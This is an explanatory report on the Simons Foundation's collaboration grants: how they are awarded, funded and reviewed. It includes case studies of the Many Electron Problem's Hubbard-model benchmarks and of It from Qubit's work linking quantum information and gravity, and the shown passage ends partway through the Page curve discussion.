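# Simons Collaborations: Long Research Grants for Teams Working on One Scientific Problem

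## How a Simons Collaboration grant works

A Simons Collaboration is a grant that pays a team of academics, usually at several universities, to work together on one scientific problem. The funder is the Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York that supports mathematics and basic science. In mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, the grant lasts four years and pays up to $2 million a year. It can be extended for three more years if a review in the fourth year goes well. The collaboration director, a tenured professor, leads the team, sets its scientific agenda and answers to the foundation for its progress. The other faculty members who run parts of the research are called principal investigators, or PIs.

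Some funders instead use the ARPA model, named after the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. They employ a programme manager, usually for a few years, to design a research programme, choose the teams, and redirect or stop their work. Anyone who wants to fund alignment theory has to choose between funding models like these. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to know that they do.

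### Where the model came from

Jim and Marilyn Simons established the foundation in 1994, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Simons Foundation*. Jim Simons, who died in 2024, chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University before leaving academia in 1978. He later launched Renaissance Technologies, one of the first investment funds to trade on quantitative models. The division that now makes the mathematics and physics grants dates from 2010, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics & Physical Sciences*.

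The collaborations began with a weekend meeting in early 2012. The Simons Foundation already had an autism research programme in which many scientists worked towards one goal, and Jim Simons wanted to try the same approach in other fields. He and his wife invited 18 scientists to Buttermilk Falls, a small resort on the Hudson River, and the biologist David Baltimore chaired the meeting. According to the foundation's *Working as a Team* (2020), the guests agreed unanimously that the idea was good, wrote criteria for it and proposed several topics. Collaborations on two of those topics, the origins of life and the activity of whole brains, started soon afterwards. The first collaborations in mathematics and physics followed in 2014. The foundation had 18 collaborations running by March 2020 and 25 on its public list in late 2026, about twenty of them in mathematics and the physical sciences.

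Experimental physicists gather by the hundreds around a particle collider because none of them could afford one alone. Theorists mostly need time, students and a blackboard, so the reason to fund them as a team is less obvious. In *Simons Collaborations*, a 2017 article from the Simons Foundation, Andrew Millis, its associate director for physics, conceded that the foundation could split the same money into individual grants and not require anybody to talk to anybody. He called the collaborations an experiment in a different way of working and thought the early signs were good, because people who would not otherwise have met were producing joint work. Millis was also directing one of the collaborations at the time, so he had an interest in their success, and he offered no comparison with theorists who had received similar sums separately.

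### The criteria

The Simons Foundation's fullest public statement of the rules is *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*, a call for applications that closed in October 2024. A proposal must start from a significant new development that opens a new area or gives an established field a new direction. Its questions may be concrete or conceptual, but there should be "little doubt" that answering them would be a major scientific milestone. The team must also have clearly defined initial activities and goals for measuring its progress.

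Under the first of these conditions, a problem must be important and difficult, and something must have happened recently that makes it easier to attack. One example is a collaboration in number theory that the Simons Foundation (2026) announced in August 2026. It studies the apparent randomness of the prime numbers and of the Riemann zeta function, a function from the mid-19th century that encodes information about the primes. Number theorists had noticed that the zeta function shares properties with Gaussian multiplicative chaos, a concept from statistical physics that describes a kind of fractal randomness. That observation led to a flurry of conjectures and proofs, and the grant pays a team to follow them up.

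In the 2024 call, the foundation uses "milestone" to mean a large scientific achievement. Many other funders use the word for a result agreed in advance, by which they judge whether a project is on course. The foundation asks only for initial measurable goals, so a team does not have to promise a particular theorem for the third year.

The foundation also looks for outstanding researchers at a range of career stages, and it lists the quality of the scientific leadership as one of its main selection criteria. Applicants should show that the foundation's support is critical to their project. The project may include experiments if the science needs them, but it cannot be mainly experimental.

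### From letter to award

An application starts with a three-page letter of intent, plus a page for references and figures. In it the prospective director describes the topic, the scientific approach, any preliminary results and the logistics of working together. Each investigator adds a short biography, but only the director lists publications and current funding. At this stage the foundation judges suitability and novelty. It gets so many enquiries that it does not advise people beforehand on whether an idea would fit, and recommends sending the letter instead. Unsuccessful teams may reapply as often as they like.

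If the foundation likes the letter, it asks for a full proposal of twelve pages, plus two for references and figures. The team must describe each PI's relevant earlier work, the planned research, and how the director will coordinate the different parts. The team must also justify a detailed four-year budget line by line, and the foundation warns that it will drop a proposal whose justification is too thin. After reviewing the proposals, the foundation may invite some teams to New York to present their plans.

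The process takes about ten months. In the round that UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025) advertised, letters were due on October 29, 2025, and full proposals on February 25, 2026. The foundation planned to send award notices on July 1 for a September 1 start, and expected to make up to three awards. The current round follows the same calendar, with letters due in late October 2026 and full proposals in late February 2027.

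### Who may take part

The director must hold a tenured or equivalent faculty post on a US or Canadian campus, in a department with a PhD programme, when applying and throughout the award. One version of UC Santa Cruz's 2025 notice mentions only the United States, which looks like a copying error. *Two open calls* (2025), the university's other notice from that round, specifies "U.S. or Canadian", as does Carleton University's *Simons Foundation*, a summary of the 2026 call.

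The Simons Foundation does not seem to apply this rule strictly. It lists Jon Keating, the director of the new number theory collaboration, as a professor at the University of Oxford, with no North American post. The foundation did not explain this in its announcement. It may have made an exception, so a strong candidate in Europe would do well to ask before giving up.

PIs can come from anywhere in the world, but the foundation does not fund institutions in China, including Hong Kong. A PI must have a tenured or tenure-track post, or the equivalent, at an educational institution. This excludes postdocs and independent researchers, who can be paid only as someone else's staff. For-profit institutions and US national laboratories cannot receive money, but the laboratories' scientists may join as unfunded members and the grant can pay for their travel.

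The PIs in a Simons Collaboration may all belong to one department. The foundation says in its FAQ that it has no "explicit or implicit aim" of funding teams from several institutions, though it expects most teams to span more than one. It suggests having at least four or five PIs. In the collaboration on arithmetic geometry and computation that began in 2017, the director and five PIs worked at five institutions, all in New England.

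### The money

A Simons Collaboration can receive up to $8 million over its first four years, an average of $2 million a year. It can spend more than $2 million in some years as long as the four-year total stays within the limit. If the foundation renews the grant at the same rate, the seven-year total would be $14 million.

The director and each PI may take up to one month of summer salary a year from the grant. This matters in the United States, where universities commonly pay professors for nine months and leave them to find the rest. The grant cannot replace salary that a university already owes. Most of the remaining money goes to postdocs, graduate and undergraduate students, research staff, visitors, workshops and travel. Computers, publication costs and a salaried administrator are also eligible. Only the director may use the grant to teach less, and must still teach at least one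 course a semester. The foundation pays for the annual meeting separately.

How far does $2 million go? The sum has to cover indirect costs, the overhead that a university charges for buildings and administration. In the Simons Foundation's *Policies & Procedures*, which it last updated in June 2026, the foundation caps these at 20% of direct costs. That is not the same as 20% of the grant. If D is the money for research itself, then

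1.2 × D = $2,000,000, so D ≈ $1,667,000.

The overhead is therefore about $333,000. Some costs carry no overhead, including tuition, equipment priced above $10,000 an item, and the part of any subcontract above $25,000. A team that spent $200,000 a year on tuition could raise its direct spending to $1.7 million.

Now divide the $1,667,000 among the investigators. It from Qubit, a collaboration on quantum information and gravity that ran from 2015 to 2022, had a director and 15 PIs on the list that the Simons Foundation keeps of finished collaborations. An equal split among 16 gives each about $104,000 a year. The result depends heavily on the size of the team:

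| Collaboration | Investigators, with director | Equal share of direct costs per year, at $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| It from Qubit | 16 | $104,000 |
| Virtues of Defects | 15 | $111,000 |
| Universal Statistics in Number Theory | 12 | $139,000 |
| Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory and Computation | 6 | $278,000 |

If a postdoc costs $80,000 a year with benefits and a month of summer pay costs $20,000, a $104,000 share pays for one of each and leaves $4,000 for travel. The actual share is smaller, because the same grant also covers workshops, an administrator and the director's teaching relief. If those take $200,000, the share drops to about $92,000. For a member of a large team, then, a Simons Collaboration provides roughly one extra postdoc and a set of colleagues to meet regularly, but it would not sustain a laboratory.

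Small teams can spend their grants on more than postdocs. The six investigators in arithmetic geometry had nearly $8 million over four years, according to ICERM's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory and Computation* (2017). ICERM is a mathematics institute at Brown University, and its director also led the collaboration. The team planned to hire programmers and staff mathematicians to enrich databases of mathematical objects such as elliptic curves, which is hard to do with one postdoc per professor.

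The director has no discretionary fund. Earlier collaborations had one, but the foundation has abolished it and now tells applicants to put every dollar into the budget of the director or of a PI. Each PI in the usual role receives a separate award, which the foundation pays to that PI's university. A director who spots a promising line of work in the second year therefore has no shared money to spend on it, though visitors, workshops and new postdocs within the existing budgets allow some flexibility.

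### The life of the grant

Once the grant starts, the director organises the team's activities. The most important is a two-day annual meeting at the foundation, which every member is expected to attend. The Wave Turbulence collaboration, for example, held its 2026 meeting on December 3 and 4. In 2020 the Simons Foundation said that collaboration leaders also met at least once a month, in person or by video.

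The director sends the foundation one scientific report a year for the whole collaboration, and each university sends its own financial statement. The foundation makes payments twice a year. It also requires grantees to post a preprint of each paper by the time they submit it to a journal, to publish under open-access licences, and to share the data and software behind their results.

Under the 2024 call, the director is responsible for research directions and personnel as the work develops, but the foundation limits changes to both. According to the accompanying FAQ, once the foundation has decided on the full proposal, a team can add PIs (faculty with their own awards) only for the renewal period, so the list of PIs is in effect closed for four years. The director can still bring in postdocs, students and unfunded collaborators. Changes to the research plan or its specific aims need the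 foundation's written approval, but small adjustments of approach do not. The director therefore has much less power to reshape the work than a programme manager has.

The foundation conducts a year-four review at the fourth annual meeting, evaluating the collaboration's scientific impact and deciding whether to fund three more years. All eight finished collaborations on the foundation's list ran for at least seven years.

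The year-four review is the scheduled decision point, but a grant can end sooner. Under its general grant policies, the Simons Foundation can withhold payments, or suspend or end a grant, if an annual report shows limited progress towards the goals, and it is the sole judge of that. Either side can also end the grant on 30 days' notice. These terms apply to all the foundation's awards and give little indication of how often it uses them on a collaboration.

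The foundation will not consider additional funding after year seven. The team may take one extension of up to twelve months, without prior approval, to spend any remaining money. The foundation allows further extensions in rare circumstances.

### How the rules have changed

The University of Guelph in Canada circulated the foundation's call for awards in 2020, which offered four years of funding with a possible three-year extension and did not rule out support beyond that. By 2024, the foundation had added a sentence ruling out any further support.

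The change was probably smaller than it looks. In March 2020 the Simons Foundation already described the commitment in mathematics and physics as "up to seven years", so the later wording seems to state a limit that applicants could have guessed. The one anomaly is the Many Electron Problem, which began in 2014. The foundation lists its end date as 2023, two years beyond the usual span, which a single twelve-month extension would not explain.

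The rule on membership changed more. In the 2020 call, the foundation allowed new PIs to join at later stages, but by 2024 it allowed them only at renewal. Because the discretionary fund has also ended, applicants must know before the work starts whom they will need and roughly what each person will cost, which is easier when the parts of the problem are already clear.

The foundation expected to make up to two awards in 2020 and up to three in 2025 and 2026. In 2024 it did not limit how many letters of intent or proposals a person could join. The 2026 call limits each investigator to two letters of intent and one full proposal, according to Carleton University's summary.

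### The awards of August 2026

The foundation announced three new collaborations in mathematics and physics in August 2026. Yair Minsky of Yale University directs one on discrete subgroups of Lie groups. The Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Will Explore Discrete Subgroups of Lie Groups* (2026) introduces the subject with a cube inside a sphere. A sphere looks the same after any turn, and a Lie group describes smooth symmetries of that kind. The cube looks the same only after particular turns, such as 90 degrees, and those turns form a discrete subgroup. Three branches of mathematics have studied discrete subgroups in their own ways, and Minsky sees signs that the branches are ready to be connected.

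Jaume Gomis of the Perimeter Institute in Canada leads the Virtues of Defects collaboration. Defects here are physical quantities that extend across a region of space-time rather than belonging to a single point. In the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Explores Defects in Physics* (2026), Gomis suggests that it may be possible to rewrite general relativity and quantum mechanics in terms of them. This aim is much more open-ended than proving a named conjecture, so the requirement for a clear achievement evidently allows ambitious programmes with no single endpoint.

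The third is Keating's Universal Statistics in Number Theory. According to the Simons Foundation, the team will apply new methods to the bounds of the zeta function, which oscillates chaotically in the region the Riemann hypothesis concerns. Keating describes the aim as progress on a collection of problems, so this programme does not depend on a single theorem either.

All three awards carry the usual terms. The foundation specified the funding source for two of them, Gomis's and Keating's. Their money comes from Simons Foundation International, a separate funder whose grants the New York foundation administers.

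In the same month the Simons Foundation (2026) announced twelve Targeted Simons Research Groups, a smaller and shorter form of team grant that lasts three years. Three of the groups study the contents of the universe (Axions, Cosmic Magnetism, and Dark Matter Dynamics), and two study planets (Organic-Rich Exoplanets, and Multiscale Physics of Clouds Across Planetary Atmospheres). Four study quantum physics (Strange Metals, Hyperbolic Quantum Matter, the Non-Equilibrium Frontier, and Decoding the Quantum Rosetta Stone). The others are Hamiltonian Dynamics and Beyond, Universality of Integrable Systems, and the Shape of Life, which applies mathematics to the evolution of biological form.

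The Simons Foundation's *Mathematics & Physical Sciences* lists between four and ten investigators for each of these teams, including the director. Some teams mix theory with laboratory work more freely than a full collaboration would. The exoplanet group, for instance, plans experiments at high pressure and temperature to learn how carbon-rich planets develop. The foundation seems to see a use for directed teamwork on a scale below $8 million, though it published no budgets with the announcement.

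### Other divisions

Simons Collaborations outside mathematics and physics work rather differently. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations in Ecology and Evolution*, a call that closed in October 2025, offers five years of funding, renewable once, with suggested budgets of $1 million to $4 million a year. Here the foundation does expect teams from several institutions and says the call is not for single-institution support. It also lets the group of PIs change as the science requires, though the budget stays largely fixed. Applicants first submit a two-page vision statement about the big idea and don't need to have settled the team by then.

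In neuroscience, the foundation has paid for experiments as well as theory, and for at least one much larger team, the Global Brain collaboration, which had more than 75 investigators by 2020. The collaboration's grants went jointly to pairs of one theorist and one experimentalist, so that the experimentalist recording the activity of hundreds of neurons had a partner with a theory of what the recordings might mean. According to the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience*, the foundation now supports three neuroscience collaborations, one of which studies how the brain's energy supply limits computation and behaviour.

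The closest comparison with the mathematics grants comes from SFARI, the foundation's autism research programme. It offered the same terms as in mathematics, $8 million over four years with a possible three more years (SFARI, 2020). But it let the director change the membership and each investigator's funding as scientific needs changed, reasoning that different stages of a project need different people. In mathematics and physics, the foundation has chosen to settle membership and funding at the start.

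## The Many Electron Problem: testing rival methods on shared cases

Electrons determine whether a material is hard or soft, whether it conducts electricity and how it reacts with other substances. Physicists have had the equations for their behaviour for roughly a century, since Paul Dirac's time, but cannot solve them directly for more than a small number of electrons. The Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem looked for better approximations. It ran from 2014 to 2023 under Andrew Millis, a physicist at Columbia University. Its members disagreed about how to approach the problem, and in much of their best-known joint work they ran their methods on the same test case and published the answers side by side.

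### Why the equations are not enough

The Hubbard model shows the difficulty in a very simple form. Electrons live on a grid of sites, like pieces on a chessboard. They can hop to a neighbouring site, and two electrons on the same site repel each other. The energy has two parts:

H = −t Σ (hops between neighbouring sites) + U Σ (sites holding two electrons)

Here t measures how readily electrons hop between sites, and U is the energy added when two electrons share a site. Electrons move almost freely when U/t is small and avoid sharing sites when it is large.

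Each site can be empty, hold an electron with spin up, hold one with spin down, or hold both. With four possibilities per site, a grid of 16 sites has 4^16 states, about 4.3 billion, and a grid of 32 sites has about 1.8 × 10^19. A quantum system can be in a combination of all its states at once, so an exact calculation has to track a number for each.

Scientists often deal with such enormous spaces by random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. With electrons this usually fails because positive and negative contributions almost cancel, which makes the sampling error grow exponentially with the size of the system. In the Simons Foundation's *Solving the “Many Electron” Problem* (2015), Emanuel Gull of the University of Michigan, a member of the collaboration, described much of the group's work as finding "clever ways around that exponential barrier".

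The Hubbard model matters outside theory because it may explain the cuprates, copper-oxide materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued since the late 1980s about whether the model contains the essential physics of these superconductors, and they could not settle the argument without first knowing what the model predicts.

### Four groups and a common target

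At the launch in March 2014, Steven White of the University of California, Irvine, said that the collaboration would connect scientists who "largely work in different fields", according to the Simons Foundation (2014). The foundation's *Many Electron Problem* describes the four initial groups. Antoine Georges led one on embedding methods, in which researchers solve a small cluster of sites accurately and treat the surroundings approximately. Gull's group worked on Monte Carlo methods, including one that samples the terms of an infinite series. White's group developed tensor networks, which store a quantum state compactly by limiting how strongly its parts can be entangled. Mark van Schilfgaarde's group was to apply the new techniques to real materials, starting with simple elements such as silicon.

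The groups overlapped from the start. Evgeny Kozik of King's College London belonged to two of them, and most of the initial plans named people in other groups whose help would be needed. The foundation's final list has 18 people: the director, five group leaders and 12 principal investigators. The grant paid for research, travel, software development and a yearly summer school.

The collaboration planned to compare methods. Gull's group was to begin by seeking a comprehensive solution of the Hubbard model, checking its results against those from embedding and tensor networks. Twenty-three physicists met at the foundation on March 17, 2014, to agree on long-term goals and some short projects. "Once we settle on the same targets, we can hope for good things," Georges said there, according to the Simons Foundation's *Foundation Hosts Kickoff for the Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron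 Problem* (2014).

### Nine methods on one model

The first large result came the following year, in *Solutions of the Two Dimensional Hubbard Model* (LeBlanc, Antipov and colleagues, 2015). The team of 25 ran nine methods on the model, varying the repulsion from U/t = 2 to 12, the number of electrons per site from 0.3 to 1, and the temperature. Their main measures were the energy per site and the double occupancy, which is how often two electrons share a site, because nearly every method can calculate both.

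They also agreed that a result had to describe an infinitely large grid and include an error estimate. Most of the methods work on small grids or clusters, so their users had to run calculations at several sizes and extrapolate. Otherwise, two groups could have disagreed simply because one had used a larger grid. Two of the nine methods could not fully meet these requirements, so the team reported finite-size values or left out the error bars for these methods.

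The table gives zero-temperature energies for U/t = 8, in units of t. "Half filling" means one electron per site on average. "One-eighth doping" means one electron in eight is missing, which is close to the conditions in which cuprates superconduct.

| Method | Half filling | One-eighth doping |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-field Monte Carlo | −0.5247 | −0.766 |
| Density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) | −0.5241 | −0.759 |
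| Density matrix embedding | −0.5234 | −0.749 |
| Fixed-node Monte Carlo | −0.5232 | −0.749 |
| Coupled cluster | −0.5191 | −0.712 |
| Projected Hartree–Fock | −0.5169 | −0.709 |

At half filling the top four methods agree to within about 0.3%. The results could also be checked against auxiliary-field Monte Carlo, which gives the exact answer in this special case, apart from a small statistical error, because the signs do not cancel.

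With one electron in eight missing, the top four spread over about 2% and the other two are off by 7%. There is also no longer a reference result to check them against, because auxiliary-field Monte Carlo now needs an approximation to control the signs, which can make the energy too low or too high. LeBlanc and colleagues warned that two other entries in this column were shaky, because the DMRG figure came from only two grid widths and the embedding figure changed with the shape of the cluster.

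Agreement to two per cent was not enough to determine which arrangement the electrons adopt. Competing arrangements differ in energy by about 0.01t per site, while the top four methods differed from each other by 0.017t. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore left the question open.

Methods that agree on energy can still disagree on other properties. At half filling and U/t = 2, auxiliary-field Monte Carlo and density matrix embedding gave nearly identical energies of −1.1763 and −1.1764, but their values for the magnetisation were 0.094 and 0.133, a difference of about 40%.

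Comparing their results with those of the other groups also led several participants to substantially improve their algorithms and error estimates. The team put its results online so that developers of later methods could check their work against the same figures.

### From a grid to atoms

The Hubbard model leaves out most of what makes real materials hard to model. In *Towards the solution of the many-electron problem in real materials*, Motta, Ceperley and colleagues (2017) studied a system closer to real materials, a row of equally spaced hydrogen atoms. Here every electron repels every other at any distance, and each atom has infinitely many orbitals instead of one. The team ran more than a dozen methods at ten spacings and compared the energy per atom.

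They started with ten atoms and one orbital per atom, a case small enough to solve exactly. Then they extrapolated twice, to an infinitely long chain and to a complete set of orbitals, and checked that the order of the two steps made no difference. The atoms turned out to sit most comfortably 1.859 Bohr radii apart, or about 0.98 ångström. The energy at that spacing was −0.5659 Hartree per atom, with an uncertainty of 0.0003. (The Hartree is the usual unit of energy in atomic physics.)

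Many of the methods came within 5% of the energy that binds the chain together, and fewer were accurate to better than a thousandth of a Hartree. Some did well only at certain spacings between the atoms. One version of coupled cluster, a standard method in chemistry, was extremely accurate near the natural spacing but broke down when the atoms were further apart. These details help a chemist choose a method more than a single ranking would.

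However, these tests covered only hydrogen atoms in a straight line. Motta and colleagues called for similar tests on more complex materials, and for tests of how electrons behave over time and at higher temperatures.

### Stripes, then superconductivity

The 2015 benchmark had not settled how the electrons arrange themselves at one-eighth doping. Zheng, Chung and colleagues (2017) returned to this question with four methods in *Stripe order in the underdoped region of the two-dimensional Hubbard model*. The benchmark had included three of them, and the fourth was a tensor network that works directly on an infinite grid.

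The team used the methods to measure each other's errors. DMRG is extremely accurate on a narrow cylinder but requires too much computation on a wide one. Auxiliary-field Monte Carlo can handle wide cylinders but has a bias of unknown size. So the team ran both on the same narrow cylinders, where any difference revealed the Monte Carlo bias. Then they used Monte Carlo on wider cylinders to find out how much the narrowness had distorted the DMRG results. In all, they studied about 100 combinations of grid shape and boundary condition.

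All four energies fell within 0.004t of −0.767t, and all four methods produced stripes, in which the missing electrons, called holes, gather in parallel lines. Between the lines, the spins alternate up and down in a chessboard pattern that flips at each line. The nearest uniform superconducting state lay about 0.01t higher, a difference the methods could now resolve.

The agreement was better than in the earlier comparison, but Zheng and colleagues were generous in calling it ten times better. The central values of the three methods common to both studies spanned 0.017t in 2015, and the whole range in 2017 was 0.008t, so the gap had roughly halved. The tenfold figure makes more sense if the weaker methods of 2015 are included. Even a halving was enough to bring the disagreement below the energy difference that mattered.

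The spacing of the stripes is less certain than their existence. Stripes that repeat every eight sites had the lowest energy in the calculations, but the energy of stripes that repeat every five sites was only 0.0005t to 0.0041t higher. In cuprates at this doping, the stripes repeat about every 4.3 sites, so the simplest Hubbard model evidently lacks something that the materials have.

Qin, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Absence of superconductivity in the pure two-dimensional Hubbard model*, tested whether the model superconducts. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs that move in step over long distances. The team added an artificial field that encourages pairing, measured the response, extrapolated to an infinite grid and then reduced the field to zero. If pairing had survived, the model would superconduct. At U/t = 8 and one-eighth doping, the remaining pairing was 0.003 ± 0.006,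 which is consistent with zero. DMRG calculations on narrow cylinders also showed pairing decaying exponentially with distance, which meant that stripe order had prevailed over superconductivity.

This answer applies to the range physicists consider relevant to cuprates, with U/t around 6 to 8 and 10% to 20% of the electrons missing. At U/t = 4 the team could not exclude a small amount of pairing, and other work shows that the model does superconduct at very weak repulsion.

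Xu, Chung and colleagues (2023) next let electrons hop diagonally across a square as well as along its sides. In *Coexistence of superconductivity with partially filled stripes in the Hubbard model*, they made the diagonal hop one-fifth as strong as the ordinary one, a realistic value for cuprates. Superconductivity appeared alongside the stripes, both with electrons missing and with extra ones. It was stronger with electrons missing, as in the real materials.

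This calculation also showed that two methods can agree on a small system that misrepresents the large one, which is a weakness of cross-checking. On narrow cylinders with extra electrons, the result depended on how the team joined the edges of the grid. One way gave strong pairing and the other gave none, and DMRG and Monte Carlo agreed with each other in both cases. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over many ways of joining the edges and using grids of up to 500 sites.

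*Absence of superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2021) contradicts this conclusion, reporting no superconductivity at U/t = 8 even with hops to second and third neighbours. It used a single method at 8% doping, which was chosen to avoid stripes and other uneven arrangements. The later work seems more convincing because it combines two methods and allows for stripes.

*Superconducting stripes in the hole-doped three-band Hubbard model* (2023) describes a "growing consensus" that the simplest model does not superconduct over an extended range of doping when the repulsion is strong. But how far stripes and superconductivity coexist in a fuller model that includes the oxygen atoms was still a major open question.

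Even the positive result is far from a full explanation of cuprates. Xu and colleagues did not calculate the temperature at which superconductivity sets in, or how current flows. They also wondered whether a simple theory exists or whether physicists will always have to simulate. The general many-electron problem, which gave the collaboration its name, also remains unsolved. LeBlanc and colleagues noted the common view that no method can solve it completely without computing time growing explosively.

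### What the grant added

The acknowledgements show roughly what the grant paid for. The two benchmark papers carry the collaboration's name under the list of authors and acknowledge funding from the Simons Foundation. Zheng and colleagues credit the collaboration grant by name for seven of their ten authors, while the other three had European funding. Qin and colleagues also use the collaboration's name, but only two of the eight authors report Simons money. Xu and colleagues do not credit the grant.

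Other funders had paid for much of the underlying work. In the 2015 benchmark paper, for example, Garnet Chan thanked the US Department of Energy for funding the development of density matrix embedding, and Shiwei Zhang and Hao Shi thanked the National Science Foundation for funding the development of auxiliary-field Monte Carlo. These methods would probably have existed without the collaboration.

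Motta and colleagues remarked that detailed benchmarks of extended systems had been rare, mainly because the calculations are so demanding. Incentives are probably also a problem, because a researcher with a separate grant gains little from months of work that may show a rival's method to be better. In the 2015 study, the specialists in coupled cluster and projected Hartree–Fock published a table in which their methods came last. A shared grant, regular meetings and joint authorship plausibly made that easier to accept.

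The stripe question allows a small comparison between using one method and using several. The doctoral thesis *Density Matrix Embedding Theory and Strongly Correlated Lattice Systems* (2018) first maps the Hubbard model with one method and leaves the order in this region open. The next chapter resolves the question in joint work with specialists in the other methods.

Millis had already led a network on many-body methods in chemistry and physics, which the US Department of Energy funded from 2011 to 2015 (Millis, 2016, *Many Body Methods from Chemistry to Physics*), so the Simons grant did not begin the effort to bring the two fields together. In the same year that the collaboration's members found stripes, Huang, Devereaux and their co-authors also found them, using DMRG and a different kind of Monte Carlo (2017, *Stripe order from the perspective of the Hubbard model*). Without the collaboration,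 physicists would very likely still have found stripes in the Hubbard model, but they would have had less reason to trust the result and might have waited longer for an answer about superconductivity.

The arrangement also depended on all the groups accepting the same equation, and on nearly all their methods being able to calculate the same quantity from it. This let the groups compare the accuracy of their results even if they disagreed about everything else.

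### Nine years and an in-house centre

In its list of finished collaborations, the Simons Foundation gives no reason for this one's two extra years. The Algorithms and Geometry collaboration also began in 2014 but ended in 2021, so an early start does not explain them. The foundation may have granted extra time to spend the remaining money, perhaps because of the pandemic, but this is a guess. The team was still planning activities late in the collaboration. Rodgers (2021), in *Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem*, announced an eight-day event at Stony Brook for June 2022, with Millis as organiser.

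By then the foundation was also supporting the same research through the Flatiron Institute, its own research institute in New York. In January 2017 it announced a Center for Computational Quantum Physics there. Georges became the director, according to Philanthropy New York's *Antoine Georges to Lead New Center for Computational Quantum Physics* (2017). The centre was to develop concepts, algorithms and software for systems of many quantum particles, work close to the collaboration's own.

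Four of the 18 people who led the collaboration or ran parts of it, including Georges, took posts at the centre. The Simons Foundation's *The Many Electron Problem* lists Millis as co-director, and Olivier Parcollet and Shiwei Zhang as senior research scientists. Millis also became managing director of the whole Flatiron Institute while remaining a professor at Columbia, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem*.

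The overlap makes the grant harder to judge. The collaboration had a scientific advisory board, but the foundation that decided on its funding also employed some of its leaders. The research on superconductivity drew support from both the grant and the centre. Zhang already had a post at the centre when the 2019 paper appeared, and by 2023 the lead author, Hao Xu, was thanking the centre for its support. The work could continue after the grant ended partly because the foundation had built a centre to house it, which a funder without its own institute could not offer.

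## It from Qubit: bringing two research communities together

The members of It from Qubit had less in common than the groups in the Many Electron Problem, who disagreed about methods but worked from the same equations. Patrick Hayden of Stanford University directed the collaboration, which ran from 2015 to 2022 and tried to join two fields. Quantum information theory studies how quantum systems store and process information, using qubits instead of ordinary bits. Research on quantum gravity looks for a theory that covers both quantum mechanics and Einstein's account of space and time. According to the Simons Foundation's *It From Qubit*, the fields were still distinct communities, "separated by significant barriers to communication and collaboration".

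### Why 2015

Some ideas had already passed between the two fields. In the late 1990s, Juan Maldacena found that certain universes with gravity are equivalent to ordinary quantum systems without gravity on the boundary of the space, rather like a hologram. Physicists call this the AdS/CFT correspondence, after the curved space on one side (anti-de Sitter space) and the type of quantum theory on the other (conformal field theory). In 2006, Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi linked the area of a surface inside such a space to entanglement on its boundary. Entanglement is a correlation between quantum systems stronger than any ordinary one.

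Then, in 2014, Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow recognised that the correspondence works like a quantum error-correcting code, which spreads data over many qubits so that losing a few does no harm. Preskill (2023) recalled in *It from Qubit* that few researchers at the time knew both subjects. John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, was one of the five people who presented the proposal to the foundation on April 30, 2015. He credited much of the recent progress to the idea that a layer of very high energy, called a firewall, might form at the edge of a black hole. Most of the members thought this idea was wrong, but refuting it took expertise in both subjects.

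The proposal covered broad questions, such as whether space-time emerges from entanglement and whether black holes have interiors. It had no shared test problem like the Hubbard model on which everyone could check their answers.

### Fellows, lessons and meetings

Most of the 16 investigators came from research on gravity and quantum fields. Hayden, Preskill and the computer scientist Dorit Aharonov were among those from quantum information. The members planned seven joint projects, each with a convener and named participants. Leonard Susskind, a string theorist at Stanford, convened one on computational complexity with eight participants, including Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. The project started from the suggestion that the interior of a black hole grows with the number of elementary steps needed to prepare the hole's quantum state.

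The collaboration also had its own postdocs, called It from Qubit fellows. Twenty-one of them attended the annual meeting in December 2017, along with 16 investigators and 15 guests, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on It From Qubit Second Annual Meeting*. That is slightly more than one fellow per investigator, about what the budget of such a large team allows. Three of the investigators, Harlow, Brian Swingle and Alexei Kitaev, were new. Under the foundation's present rules, they could not have joined until the renewal.

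Two of the seven talks that year were lessons for the gravity theorists. At the members' request, Preskill explained what the next quantum computers would be able to do. Aaronson went through computer scientists' assumptions about which problems are hard, concentrating on definitions so that physicists could frame their own questions and judge what they might be able to prove.

Kitaev presented work with a former fellow, Beni Yoshida, on recovering information from the radiation of a black hole. Nearly everyone had expected this to take a quantum computer exponentially long, but Kitaev and Yoshida found a much faster method that works under assumptions the Simons Foundation called plausible. The grant was meant to encourage this kind of exchange, in which researchers use a method from quantum computing to answer a question from gravity.

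During the pandemic, members held an online seminar about every two weeks, according to the It from Qubit Collaboration's *Virtual Seminar Series*. The collaboration also sponsored workshops at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton just before its annual meetings, including a three-day workshop advertised in the institute's *It from Qubit Conference* (2021).

### The Page curve

The best-known advance of these years concerns whether black holes destroy information. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole slowly radiates away its energy until nothing is left. In his calculation, the radiation is featureless heat with no record of what fell in. This conflicts with quantum mechanics, in which the exact final state of a system determines its initial state.

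Physicists track the information using the entanglement entropy, which measures the entanglement between the radiation and what remains of the black hole. In Hawking's calculation, each escaping particle is entangled with a partner inside the black hole, so the entropy rises until the black hole is gone. Don Page conjectured that if information survives, the entropy must instead rise and then fall.

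A toy model shows why. Suppose a black hole consists of 100 qubits in a random state and emits them one at a time. After 30 have left, the entropy is about 30 bits. After 80 have left it is only about 20, because the 20 remaining qubits cannot support any more entanglement, and at the end it is zero. Hawking's reasoning would give 80 bits and then 100. The rise and fall is called the Page curve, and its peak is the Page time. For a real black hole, the area of the horizon sets the limit:

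S = min(S_rad, A/4G)

Here S_rad is Hawking's rising entropy, A is the area of the horizon and G is Newton's constant, in units where the other constants equal one.

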